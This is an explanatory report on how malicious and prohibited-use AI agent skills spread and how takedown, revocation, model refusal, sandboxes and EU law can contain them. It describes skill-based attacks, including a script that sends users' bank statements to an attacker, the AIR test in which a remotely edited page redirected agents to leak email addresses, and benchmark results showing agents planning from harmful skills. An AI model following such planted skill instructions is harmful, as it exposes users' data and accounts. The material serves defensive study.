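Most locally written skills are probably routine instructions for a particular project. But someone who wants a prohibited-use skill can ask an agent to write one, and if the agent agrees, they may never need a marketplace. GitHub could remove the skill from a public repository, but not from their laptop.

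### How long removed packages stay available

No study appears to have measured how long skills remain available after a takedown. Studies of software packages offer an analogy, because other services keep copies of packages as well as skills.

The clearest evidence comes from Go, a programming language whose packages developers can download through a public proxy. The proxy keeps a copy of each version so that old software still works if the original disappears. Bae and Yagemann (2026), in *Beyond Takedown*, studied a campaign that had put malicious versions of ordinary packages on GitHub. In June 2025, 74 repositories whose packages had reached the proxy were already gone from GitHub. A month later, the researchers could still download all 74 packages from the proxy.

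Bae and Yagemann also report that in July the proxy supplied at least 99.4% of the 1,586 malicious package versions whose repositories were missing from GitHub in August. This is weaker evidence that copies outlast a takedown, because some of those repositories may still have been online in July. After Bae and Yagemann reported the problem, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 package versions on the proxy.

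Python's PyPI has many mirrors, servers that regularly copy its packages. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that some mirroring software may not copy deletions. Using download records for 861 files, it also found that 72.34% of malicious packages were last downloaded long after they were discovered. Some of those later downloads may have come from mirrors or researchers.

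*IntelliRadar* (2024) found more than 1,000 malicious packages on five PyPI mirrors, 781 of them on the Tsinghua mirror. Mirrors receive no formal notice when PyPI removes a package. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) took advantage of this by searching 23 mirrors of npm, PyPI and RubyGems for packages that the main registries had removed.

Leftover skills could be less of a problem than leftover packages because somebody usually has to find and install them, whereas a developer whose tools use a mirror may download an old package without noticing where it came from. But they could also be more of a problem because copies of a skill may be in hundreds of repositories with different owners, whereas Google could clean up one central proxy.

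### Whether faster removal is enough

Li and colleagues argue that faster removal alone can't solve the problem, because the skill format provides no way to notify a client that a marketplace has withdrawn an installed skill. They point out that in the July campaign, copies remained even though the platforms acted within 12 hours. They therefore call for a revocation channel.

Li and colleagues' main argument is right, but two of their details go further than the evidence. Zenity Labs said only that copies "may remain" in other repositories and aggregators, and didn't report finding any. Li and colleagues also say the attacker put the setup guide in seven locations, so removing one left the others available. According to the original timeline, all seven were in the same repository, so removing that repository would have removed them all.

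It also matters which delay gets shorter. Suppose that a malicious skill gets 500 installs a day, each by a different person, and that the marketplace removes it 12 hours after somebody detects it. These are invented numbers, but the delays resemble those in July:

```
copies installed = 500 x (days until detection + 0.5)

detected after 21 days:   500 x 21.5         = 10,750
detected after 2 hours:   500 x (2/24 + 0.5) = about 292
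```

If detection takes 21 days, removing the skill immediately instead of 12 hours later would prevent only 250 installs, or about 2% of the total. Detecting it after two hours would prevent about 97%. As with the MCP Registry, detecting the problem sooner matters far more than responding faster to a report.

Now suppose 40% of users delete their copy within 30 days and mirrors supply another 10 copies a day. These rates are also invented, since nobody seems to have measured either for skills.

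| | Detected after 21 days | Detected after 2 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Copies installed before removal | 10,750 | 292 |
| Copies left after 40% of users delete theirs | 6,450 | 175 |
| Copies from mirrors over 30 days | 300 | 300 |
| Total after 30 days | 6,750 | 475 |

Early detection still leaves far fewer copies, but most of the remaining 475 now come from mirrors. If detection took 21 days, users would have to delete more than 98% of their copies to bring the total down to 475.

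The result is different for a prohibited-use skill because its users want to keep it. If nobody deletes a copy and mirrors supply 10 copies a day for a year, the total is 14,400 with late detection and 3,942 with early detection, a reduction of about 73%. Mirrors supply 93% of the remaining 3,942, so finding and removing them would prevent more copies than an even faster first takedown.

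## Ways to disable installed copies

A takedown could reach installed copies through revocation, in which clients check a list of dangerous skills before loading any skill. Someone has to identify the dangerous skill, publish a list that clients can trust, and get clients to check it. The client then has to warn the user, disable the copy, or delete it.

In the earlier example of a skill that turns bank statements into spreadsheets, the second version adds a script that sends every statement to the developer's server. A good revocation system would stop that version from running on every machine that has it and leave the harmless first version alone.

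### Identifying the skill

The list could identify the skill by its name, its publisher or a content hash, which is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and two different files almost never share one.

| Identifier | What the client needs | What it misses | What it can disable by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | The skill's name | Renamed copies | Unrelated skills with that name, and harmless versions |
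| Publisher | Proof of who made the copy | New accounts, and copies that other people republish | The publisher's harmless skills |
| Content hash | The files and an agreed way to hash them | Copies with even a tiny change | Very little, if the listed file is harmful |

Names are easy to change and imitate. Anthropic provides a validation tool that rejects plugin names resembling those of its own plugins, even if the author varies the capitals or punctuation. But Claude Code still installs and loads plugins that fail this check. A plugin can also have one name in the marketplace's catalogue and another in its own manifest, so the list has to specify which name it uses.

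Revoking a plugin by version number can still disable harmless copies. If a developer changes a plugin's files but leaves its version at 1.0.0, existing users generally keep the old files, according to Anthropic, while new users would get the changed ones. Revoking version 1.0.0 would disable both sets of copies, even if only one is harmful.

Identifying the publisher requires a signature, because anyone can type someone else's name into a skill's metadata. Kapner found no code signing in the Claude Code plugin marketplace. Even with signatures, revoking one publisher's skills would miss the many copies that other people republish.

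Hashes are much more precise, but a single changed character defeats them. SHA-256, a widely used method, gives these results for two nearly identical texts:

```
Text     First 16 characters of the hash
hello    2cf24dba5fb0a30e
Hello    185f8db32271fe25
```

An agent would read both texts as the same greeting, but a client with only the first text's hash wouldn't recognise the second. An attacker can therefore avoid a hash list by adding a space, and an honest user can do so by accident when correcting a typo. Exact matching missed most of the duplicates that Zhu and colleagues found.

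Clients also need to agree on how to hash a folder. They have to put the files in the same order, ignore any that the operating system adds, and allow for Git changing the line endings of text files on Windows. If a skill saves notes in its own folder, the folder's hash changes each time.

Hashing each file separately avoids some of these problems. For the bank-statement skill, the list could include only the hash of the script that sends the statements, which would catch that script in any folder. This works less well when the harm is in the written instructions, since an attacker can reword them without changing their meaning.

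### Publishing a list and checking it

The list's publisher signs it with a private cryptographic key, and clients use the matching public key to detect forged or altered lists. A hypothetical list with one entry could look like this:

```
list number:  418
valid until:  12 December 2026
file hash:    [SHA-256 hash of the harmful script]
action:       disable
reason:       sends bank statements to an outside server
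appeals:      [address where the developer can object]
signature:    [covers everything above]
```

Without the list number and expiry date, an attacker could send the client an old list, with a genuine signature, from before the script was added. The signature shows who published the list but not whether its entries are correct. Anyone who steals the private key can sign a list that disables whatever they choose.

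Expiry dates can also cause failures. Firefox normally runs only add-ons that Mozilla has signed, and when one of Mozilla's certificates expired in May 2019, the browser disabled nearly all of its users' add-ons. A skill client that refused to load anything once its list expired could fail in the same way. If it kept using the old list, people could keep working, but malware could protect itself by blocking the connection to the list's server.

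The client should check a skill each time it is loaded, because many malicious skills are harmless when people install them. Open sessions need separate handling. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code updates a plugin in the background, the running session keeps the version it already loaded. If revocation worked the same way, an agent that had been running for days could keep using a revoked skill. The skill's instructions would also stay in the conversation unless the client ended the session.

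A malicious skill may also try to turn off the check. If an ordinary settings file controls whether the client checks the list, a script running with the user's access rights can edit that file. Administrators can put the control in managed settings, which users and projects can't override.

### Warning, disabling or deleting

A warning leaves the decision to the user, who may ignore it or never see it if the agent runs unattended. Disabling the skill stops the client from loading it but keeps the files, so a security team can examine them and the user can recover any work saved there. Deleting the files also protects other clients that read the same folder, but it destroys evidence and any changes the user made, and it doesn't remove programs the skill installed elsewhere.

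For the bank-statement skill, the client should probably disable the copy and explain why. Disabling it stops further leaks, and nearly every user would want that. The user needs the explanation because they may have to tell their bank about statements that have already leaked.

Even deletion does little against someone who wants a prohibited-use skill and has a backup.

### What Claude Code does when a plugin disappears

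Claude Code copies most plugins into a folder on the user's machine, so removing a plugin from its marketplace doesn't by itself delete the installed files. As Anthropic described the process in September 2026, the marketplace's owner can tell clients about the removal by adding an entry to the catalogue:

```
"renames": { "statement-converter": null }
```

If a marketplace owner adds a null entry for a removed plugin, Claude Code deletes the plugin's entry from a user's settings the next time it starts and shows a notice that the marketplace has removed it. This should stop the plugin from loading, though its files may remain on disk. If the owner doesn't add the null entry, or the user has a Claude Code version before 2.1.193, which ignores it, the user sees a "plugin-not-found" error instead.

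This is fairly close to revocation, but it depends on the marketplace's owner, who may be the attacker. The notice tells users that the plugin is gone but doesn't tell them to change their passwords, and they could easily mistake the removal for routine housekeeping.

Claude Code also needs an up-to-date catalogue. By default, it automatically refreshes most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not the community marketplace or third-party ones. Users of those marketplaces presumably won't learn of a removal until they refresh the catalogue themselves. Claude Code also doesn't automatically update plugins that an administrator has built into a container image (a ready-made software environment), so the administrator has to update the image.

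Users can also remove a whole marketplace. Claude Code lists the plugins they installed from it, asks for confirmation, and then uninstalls them all. This is useful if the marketplace itself is malicious, but excessive if only one of its plugins is.

Administrators can block a marketplace across an organisation. Claude Code checks for blocks when someone adds a marketplace and when it installs, updates or refreshes a plugin. Anthropic doesn't include a check for when an installed plugin loads, so existing copies may keep running. They also stop receiving updates, including any fixes.

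An organisation can also turn off Skills altogether. According to Anthropic, this removes skills and plugins that have already synced from people's accounts to Claude Code. Anthropic can therefore remotely remove files from users' machines, at least when it put them there. But turning off Skills to get rid of one bad skill would also remove all the organisation's other synced skills, so it is usually better to remove the bad one from the organisation's library.

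These measures work only if Claude Code has a record of where a plugin came from. Anthropic explains that a developer can load a plugin directly from a folder for one session, or save it in their own skills directory. Neither copy has a marketplace entry to remove. Administrators can disable the command-line options that load plugins this way, but people can still save files in the skills directory.

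### OpenClaw, skills.sh and Cursor

OpenClaw's *插件*, a Chinese-language reference page, lists commands to disable, uninstall or update plugins. Someone has to run those commands, and OpenClaw doesn't appear to disable installed skills automatically after a takedown on ClawHub.

ClawHub's policy of publishing security warnings covers its own service and software. OpenClaw tells people to report flaws in a third-party skill's code to the skill's publisher, but this is of little use if the skill is malicious.

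The skills.sh tool evidently didn't disable installed copies after the July campaign, since users had to delete them by hand.

Cursor warns plugin authors that it may delist their plugins if they don't fix reported problems. That threat gives honest authors a reason to act, but delisting alone wouldn't disable an installed plugin.

### Approving each version

Li and colleagues criticise the way a single approval gives a skill lasting trust. Two proposals would limit that trust. One ties the user's approval to a hash of the approved files, so the client must get approval again after any change. The other requires new approval only after a large change, such as a new script or a request for network access.

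Under the first proposal, the client would ask the user before running the second version of the bank-statement skill. It would also ask after every spelling correction, and users who see such prompts every week will probably stop reading them.

The second proposal produces fewer prompts but needs a good definition of a large change. The malicious version of postmark-mcp added only one line, so counting changed lines would have missed it. Checking for new permissions might have missed it too, because the tool already had permission to send emails.

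Claude Code already has some of the features needed for the first proposal. A marketplace's owner can pin a plugin to one commit in a Git repository or to the hash of a ZIP file. If the ZIP file doesn't match that hash, Claude Code won't install it. This protects users from unannounced changes to the files, but the owner chooses the version and can switch everyone to another.

Tying a plugin to a commit can also make the plugin harder to withdraw. On GitHub, people can still install that commit after the developer deletes the branch or version tag that pointed to it, as long as the commit remains reachable in the repository.

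Claude Code asks for renewed approval in one special case, where a command run on the user's machine produces the plugin's files. Claude Code shows the user the exact command, and the user must approve any later change the marketplace makes to it. If the same command later produces different files, Claude Code by default installs them as a new version and notifies the user without asking for approval again.

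Instructions from outside the folder create the same problem. If SKILL.md includes an instruction to follow the steps on a web page, someone can edit the page without changing the folder or its hash, so neither proposal triggers a new prompt. A script that downloads and runs a program has the same weakness.

In the July campaign, the attacker changed the files once, to add the setup guide. If approval had been tied to a version, people with an older, harmless copy could have refused that update. But if they had approved it, the attacker could then have replaced the program on the server without triggering another prompt. To prevent this, the client would have to check the downloaded program as well, or block the download.

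### How browsers, code editors and phones do it

Firefox checks installed add-ons against a blocklist that Mozilla maintains. Mozilla can impose a hard block, which the user can't reverse, or a soft block, which disables the add-on but lets the user turn it back on. Microsoft keeps a similar list of extensions it has identified as malicious, and its code editor, VS Code, automatically uninstalls them.

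In March 2011, Google remotely deleted malicious apps from Android phones after attackers had put them in Android Market, its app store at the time. The apps had reached about 260,000 phones. Google also removed them from the store and sent the affected phones a security update to undo the attackers' changes. It said the attackers had probably obtained only information about the devices, such as their identification numbers.

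That response could reach people who had never heard of the attack. Google still needed the separate update to deal with what the deleted apps had left behind. A client that deletes a malicious skill may also need to repair the agent's settings and standing instructions.

### Why skills are harder to revoke

Google could act quickly because it controlled the store and could delete apps from phones. Android apps also have signatures and fixed package names, so Google could tell which ones to remove. A skill, by contrast, needs only a name, a description and some text, and the company that lists it often doesn't make the client that runs it.

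Because many clients read the same format, a folder that Claude Code disabled but left on disk could still load in another client. Deleting the folder would prevent that, unless the user had a second copy. Revocation would also miss copies in clients that don't check the list and copies that don't match a listed hash. As an invented example, if clients that check the list held 60% of a skill's copies, and 75% of those copies matched a listed hash, revocation would reach 45% of all copies.

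A shared standard could help by settling how to hash a folder and what a revocation list should contain, but each client's maker would still have to implement it. The Agentic AI Foundation would be the obvious body to write the standard, since it now looks after the skill format. It isn't clear whether the foundation plans to add a signature requirement or a revocation channel.

Even if every client checked for banned skills, a user could open SKILL.md and paste the instructions into a prompt. The client would receive an ordinary message, with no skill to look up. To stop this, it would have to compare everything people type with banned text, which would be intrusive, and users could easily evade the check by rewording the instructions. Pasting works less well for skills that depend on scripts, but the user can copy the scripts too.

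### The objection to remote deletion

A company that can delete a dangerous skill can also delete one that a competitor wrote, a government dislikes or a scanner wrongly flagged. The files are on the user's own machine, and the user may have spent weeks adapting them.

In 2009, Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindles because the seller had no right to publish them. A student who had made notes on *1984* for school sued. In the settlement, Amazon agreed not to delete books from Kindles in the US except in certain cases, such as to protect customers from harmful code. A similar exception for skills would cover the bank-statement skill but probably not a skill that helps students hide AI-written essays.

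Companies also misjudge what is malicious. In February 2025, Microsoft removed two VS Code themes with nearly nine million installations between them from its marketplace and uninstalled them from users' editors, after researchers reported suspicious code. The developer blamed an outdated software component, and in March Microsoft apologised and restored the themes.

A mistaken revocation usually does more damage than a mistaken takedown, because it also disables the skill for people who already rely on it. If ClawHub had automatically revoked every skill that VirusTotal flagged, it would have disabled far more clean skills than malicious ones. A person should therefore confirm a skill is malicious before a client disables it, even though this takes longer.

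Companies can reduce the damage from mistakes with warnings, appeals and user overrides. A warning doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so it suits doubtful cases. An appeal lets an honest developer get a mistaken revocation reversed, though users lose the skill in the meantime. With a user override, anyone who trusts the skill can turn it back on immediately.

Attackers can also exploit overrides. The ClawHavoc attackers used skills to persuade people to install a separate program, so attackers could use a similar skill to persuade people to ignore the warning and re-enable the skill. The client could make this harder by stating the specific harm, such as "This skill sends your bank statements to another company", and requiring the user to confirm the override outside the conversation with the agent.

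Letting users override a revocation does little harm when the skill is malicious, because few people would knowingly let their passwords be stolen. But it makes revocation almost useless against a prohibited-use skill, since the user wants the skill and will turn it back on. A company could remove the override for those skills, but it would then be deciding what people may keep on their own computers, and anyone determined to use the skill could still paste its text into a prompt.

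## Other controls on skills in circulation

A takedown only stops one service from supplying a skill, and few clients can revoke the copies people already have. The company that runs the model can still make it refuse to follow the skill, and an employer can restrict what the skill does on work machines. A hosting company can shut down a server the skill needs. Authorities and copyright owners can take legal action.

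### How common prohibited-use skills are

Refusal by the model matters most for prohibited-use skills, since their users won't cooperate with controls on their own machines. *HarmfulSkillBench*, published by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues in April 2026, provides a large count of these skills. The researchers collected skills from ClawHub and from Skills.Rest, a directory that mostly links to files on GitHub. They used GPT-5.4-Mini to score each skill's name, description and section headings against a list of uses that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict.

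The model flagged 4.93% of the skills, but that figure overstates the share meant for prohibited uses. About a third of the flagged skills gave legal, medical, financial or similar advice without providing for human review or disclosing the use of AI. The companies' policies allow such advice with those safeguards. One of these skills used published clinical methods to estimate intensive-care patients' risk of death.

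| Marketplace | Skills examined | All flagged | Flagged for a prohibited use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 26,629 | 2,355 (8.8%) | 1,607 (6.0%) |
| Skills.Rest | 71,811 | 2,503 (3.5%) | 1,568 (2.2%) |
| Both | 98,440 | 4,858 (4.9%) | 3,175 (3.2%) |

Even 3.2% is uncertain. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they judged about a quarter of the skills above the cut-off to be acceptable. On the other hand, the model didn't read the full instructions, so it would have missed a harmful skill with an innocent description and headings.

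Prohibited-use skills come from many more accounts than malicious ones do. In *MalSkillBench*, two accounts were responsible for 569 of the 703 malicious skills (81%). The 2,355 skills that Jiang and colleagues flagged on ClawHub came from 1,626 accounts, and the busiest 1% of those accounts published only 10.6% of them. Banning a few accounts can therefore remove most of a malicious campaign but would barely reduce the number of prohibited-use skills.

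The flagged skills were also slightly more popular than others on ClawHub, with a median of 261 downloads against 229. After the researchers reported their findings, the marketplaces removed some of the skills.

### How often models refuse

Jiang and colleagues then tested six models on 130 prohibited-use skills. They took 81 from the two marketplaces and wrote the other 49 to cover uses that were rare there, such as election interference. Each model received a harmful request without the skill, then the same request after reading the skill. In a third test, the model read the skill and had to plan how to carry out the skill's purpose, but the user didn't mention a harmful task.

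| Model | Refused the request without the skill | Refused the same request with the skill | Refused to plan from the skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% | 26% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100% | 99% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 67% | 8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99% | 72% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 81% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74% | 45% | 0% |
| Average | 91% | 65% | 15% |

The models could often recognise the harm. In half of the skill-model pairings, the model planned from the skill without objecting but refused once the user spelled out the harmful task. Jiang and colleagues conclude that training models to refuse users' requests doesn't carry over well to skills, and recommend training them on skills too.

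The table also shows how an updated model can disable an old skill. Given the same files, GPT-4o refused only 26% of the explicit requests, while the newer GPT-5.4-Mini refused 99%. OpenAI didn't have to find or change any copies of the skills. The two models differ in many ways, so the test can't show which change caused the higher refusal rate. GPT-5.4-Mini still planned from about half of the skills.

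All six models are now outdated, and newer ones may do better than any of them. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning where they could, and they didn't test a Claude model. They judged written plans rather than actions, so a plan that counted as harmful might not have worked. GPT-5.4-Mini flagged the skills, drafted the requests and judged the answers, including its own. Human reviewers agreed with its verdicts on refusal in 92% of the 99 answers they checked.

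For skills that give risky but permitted advice, models refused less than 1% of the time on average in all three tests. A short instruction was much more effective. When the researchers told the models to recommend review by a qualified person, on average at least 94% of answers did so. A client's maker could add a similar instruction for all users, which would leave useful skills available.

### Hosted models and open weights

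When a client loads a skill for a hosted model, it sends the text of SKILL.md to the company that runs the model. The company can therefore check a skill that no marketplace listed, including one the user wrote. It can refuse the request, or suspend the account if it sees repeated abuse. The skill then stops working with that company's models.

The company sees less of a skill's scripts, because an agent can run a script without reading it. A suspended user can also open another account or take the folder to a competitor. Someone suspended because their lawful security tests look like an attack would lose access to the model for all their other work.

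These controls fail if the user runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Three of the six models in the test have open weights: Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Even if DeepSeek releases a successor that refuses every prohibited-use skill, someone who has V3.2 can keep using that version, which refused fewer than half of the explicit requests with a skill. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to refuse less.

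Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can replace the model or close the account. Someone running a smaller model on their own computer doesn't depend on a host. Small models can follow skills well, as Qwen3.5-9B did with GPT-4o's library of household procedures, though harmful tasks may be harder for them.

### Whether models resist malicious skills

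With a malicious skill, the user makes an ordinary request and the harmful content is in the skill's files. Models seem to handle this poorly. *SkillHarm* (Ning, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents rarely refused openly. Many attacks failed only because the agent never opened the poisoned file, and attacks succeeded much more often when it did. Skill scanners and protective instructions in the system prompt didn't reliably help.

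*SkillHarm* covered eight model-client pairings, including Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. In some tests, a skill changed its own files during one task, and the researchers gave the agent the altered version for the next task. A model that judged the skill safe the first time would therefore have to judge it again.

An agent's safety depends on its client as well as its model. *SkillSafetyBench* (Xu, 2026) tested 155 attacks in which the user's request was harmless and the danger came from the skill or other files. The attacks consistently led to unsafe behaviour, but the pattern of failures varied with the combination of model and client. A company that makes its model safer therefore can't assume the improvement will be the same in every client.

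### Limits set by an organisation

An employer can act without waiting for a marketplace or a model company, and its rules can cover every copy of a skill on the machines it manages. The simplest rule is a list of permitted marketplaces, which Claude Code administrators can put in managed settings.

An employer that approves someone else's marketplace is trusting its owner with future changes. Anthropic's Chinese-language guide, *创建和分发 plugin marketplace*, explains that users can pin a marketplace's catalogue to a branch or tag but not to a specific commit, so the owner can add plugins after the employer has approved it. An employer can avoid this by keeping its own catalogue and pinning each plugin in it to a commit that someone has checked.

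Some security products let an organisation approve individual skills. Palo Alto Networks' *Trust and Remove Trusted Skills* describes one that ties approval to a hash of the skill's files. A trusted version passes all later scans, even if they find serious problems. If an administrator approves a skill by mistake, better scanners won't block it until someone withdraws the approval.

File permissions can also stop unauthorised people from altering a skill. Red Hat (2026) considers this risk fairly low, because an attacker would already need access to the machine's files. Permissions may be more useful against skills that rewrite themselves, as some did in the SkillHarm tests, if the agent runs under an account that can't change the skill folder.

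Unlike these measures, a sandbox limits what an approved skill can do once it runs. For the skill that turns bank statements into spreadsheets, an administrator could give the agent access to one folder of statements and block all network connections. The malicious second version could still read the statements, but it couldn't send them to the developer's server.

That works because the task needs no connection. If the skill also has to upload the spreadsheet to an accounting service, the administrator must allow that address, and a malicious skill could try to send the statements to the attacker's account there. The postmark-mcp server leaked messages in much the same way, through the email access it needed to work.

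Choosing the right limits is also difficult because skills don't have to declare what they need. Li and colleagues argue that this leaves users and auditing tools unable to tell whether a sandbox is tight enough. An administrator can start by blocking everything and add permissions when a task fails, but that takes time, and impatient employees may look for a way around the limits.

Sandboxes do little to stop a skill that writes phishing emails, because the skill may not need access to files or the network. An employer could still notice the skill on a work laptop and remove it, but the employee can use the same skill on a personal computer. People who don't work for an organisation have no administrator to remove it.

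### Shutting down what a skill depends on

Many skills send the agent to a web page, a server or a package outside their folder. Whoever controls that resource can change what installed copies do, and shutting it down can disable them. AIR, a security firm, showed this in a test it published on 22 June 2026.

AIR made a skill for designing web pages that relied on an outside page the firm controlled. Every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe, because they examined only the files in the package, according to The Hacker News (2026). AIR got the skill into a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars and advertised it on Instagram. After people had installed it, AIR changed the outside page, and agents that used the skill followed the new instructions, sending AIR the user's email address and doing nothing else.

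AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of every one. AIR is the only source for these claims, and both The Hacker News and The Next Web point this out about the number of agents. AIR was about to launch a managed skill marketplace, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large.

The method is better supported than the numbers. Trail of Bits, another security firm, had got past ClawHub's detector and several other scanners three weeks earlier. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced AIR's skill on GitHub and found the file still available in September.

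If a criminal had run the same operation, deleting that file from GitHub would have stopped some new installations but left existing copies working. Closing the outside page would have cut off all the copies from their harmful instructions at once, without anyone having to locate them. The web host or the domain registrar could do this.

This approach can only work for skills that depend on something outside their folder. AIR surveyed 142,836 skills and found that 17,822 (12.5%) relied on outside instructions that it considered untrusted. PromptArmor, a security vendor, used a much broader count and found that 52.1% of 1,046,413 skills used an outside package or web address. The other 48% had no such package or address to shut down. Most of the outside references are probably harmless, and a skill may work well without the page it mentions.

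Malicious skills more often depend on outside resources. Most of those in *MalSkillBench* rely on a separately installed program, and if the program's host removes it, the skill can't infect anyone new. Twelve of the 703 skills were instead written to change the agent's goals, identity or safety rules, which they could attempt with text alone.

Some prohibited-use skills also depend on an outside company's service. Jiang and colleagues describe one on ClawHub, with 215 downloads, that used a company's API to generate sexual content. That company could block the requests regardless of which model the user had. Another skill explained how to crack passwords with tools that run on the user's own computer, so no outside company could switch it off.

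Attackers can prepare for a shutdown by listing several addresses. They can also put their instructions on a large, legitimate site that a network administrator can't reasonably block, though the site itself can remove the page. It is safer for the registrar to keep a domain and point it to a harmless server than to delete it, because somebody else could buy a deleted domain. The server can also record how many copies of the skill still contact it.

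### Notices under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't mention skill marketplaces, but it covers hosting services, which store information at their users' request, if they have a substantial connection to the EU, wherever the provider is based. ClawHub fits fairly clearly because it stores the files that publishers upload. The MCP Registry stores the metadata that publishers send. An aggregator that collects listings on its own initiative is a less certain case.

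It is also less certain that the Act covers volunteer projects, since it applies to services "normally provided for remuneration". However, the European Commission has put Wikipedia under the Act's strictest rules, so a free service can still be covered.

Article 16 requires every hosting service, however small, to let people report illegal content electronically and to decide on each notice in a timely and careful way. If a notice makes the illegality clear, a service that doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. Article 17 generally requires the service to give the publisher reasons for a removal, which should help honest developers challenge a mistake.

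"Any individual or entity" has the right to send a notice, including someone who has never used the marketplace. ClawHub requires people to sign in before reporting a dangerous skill, which would be hard to reconcile with that right if there were no other way to send a notice.

A skill that steals passwords would normally count as illegal content, because EU law requires member states to criminalise the intentional distribution of programs designed mainly to attack computer systems. Security-testing skills are harder to judge, because the offence depends on what the distributor intended. A skill that rewrites essays to get past AI detectors may break a platform's rules without breaking any law, in which case a notice about it wouldn't legally oblige the platform to remove it.

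The Act also bars member states from imposing a general duty on services to monitor what they store. It can make a marketplace respond faster to a report, but it doesn't require the marketplace to look for malicious skills, and late detection caused most of the harm in July. A notice must also give the exact location of the content, so someone has to find each hosted copy before reporting it.

### Copyright notices

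Copyright lets the owner of a skill's text or code ask a host to remove unauthorised copies. This could help a developer whose skill an attacker has copied and altered. But many skills have open-source licences that allow copying and changes. The developer of such a skill can make a copyright complaint only if the attacker broke the licence, for example by removing the author's name.

Copyright is a poor tool against prohibited-use skills. Their authors often want them shared, and nobody else has the right to make a copyright complaint. Copyright also protects the wording of instructions but not the method they describe, so a user could ask an agent to rewrite the skill from scratch. US copyright law requires a human author, so a skill written almost entirely by an agent may have no copyright owner.

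Under the US procedure, a publisher can send a counter-notice if a complaint was mistaken. The host then generally restores the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner goes to court. GitHub usually requires owners to list each fork, which slows removal when there are many copies.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices that businesses supply in the EU. As adopted in 2024, it applies in full from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them what they can do about it.

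That last duty could help people who already have a copy installed. If the Act covers a plugin, its manufacturer has to warn existing users about a flaw that attackers are using. Anthropic's directory terms don't require that warning.

The Act probably covers plugins that companies sell and commercial clients such as Claude Code. It doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, which would exclude many skills on GitHub. It also defines software as computer code, so a skill made up only of written instructions may not qualify, even though an agent follows them much as it would run a program.

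Open marketplaces may also fall outside the Act. Under its recitals, merely hosting software in an open repository doesn't count as supplying it on the market. But a marketplace that distributes plugins as part of its own business could have duties as a distributor.

From December 2027, national authorities will also be able to order the withdrawal or recall of a dangerous product, though an anonymous attacker will ignore the order. Recalling a skill might mean asking users to delete their copies or asking a client's maker to disable them, but the Act doesn't explain how this would work for a folder of text.

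Anyone who uses a skill for fraud can be prosecuted under criminal law, whichever model they run. Police may seize the computer and the copies of the skill on it, though usually only after somebody has been harmed.

### Takedown and the alternatives in three cases

The three cases differ in whether the user wants the skill gone and whether a company controls the model.

| Control | Malicious skill | Prohibited-use skill on a hosted model | Prohibited-use skill on a local open-weight model |
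|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown | Stops new installations from that service; existing copies remain | Makes the skill harder to find; users keep their copies | Makes the skill harder to find; users keep their copies |
| The model | Unreliable, because agents rarely refuse and may run scripts unread | Can stop any copy, even a private one; fails if the model accepts an indirect request or the user changes provider | Depends on the version the user keeps; its maker can't update it or suspend the user |
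| The organisation | Can block the skill or limit the damage on managed machines | Can block it on managed machines; fails on personal ones | Can block the skill and the model on managed machines; fails on personal ones |
| Outside resources | Can disarm all copies that need the resource; can't undo earlier theft | Works only if the skill needs an outside service | Works only if the skill needs an outside service |
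| The law | Can make a host act on a notice; may require a manufacturer to warn users of an exploited flaw | Can make a host remove illegal skills; police can pursue the user | Can make a host remove illegal skills; police can pursue the user, but no model company has records of the use |
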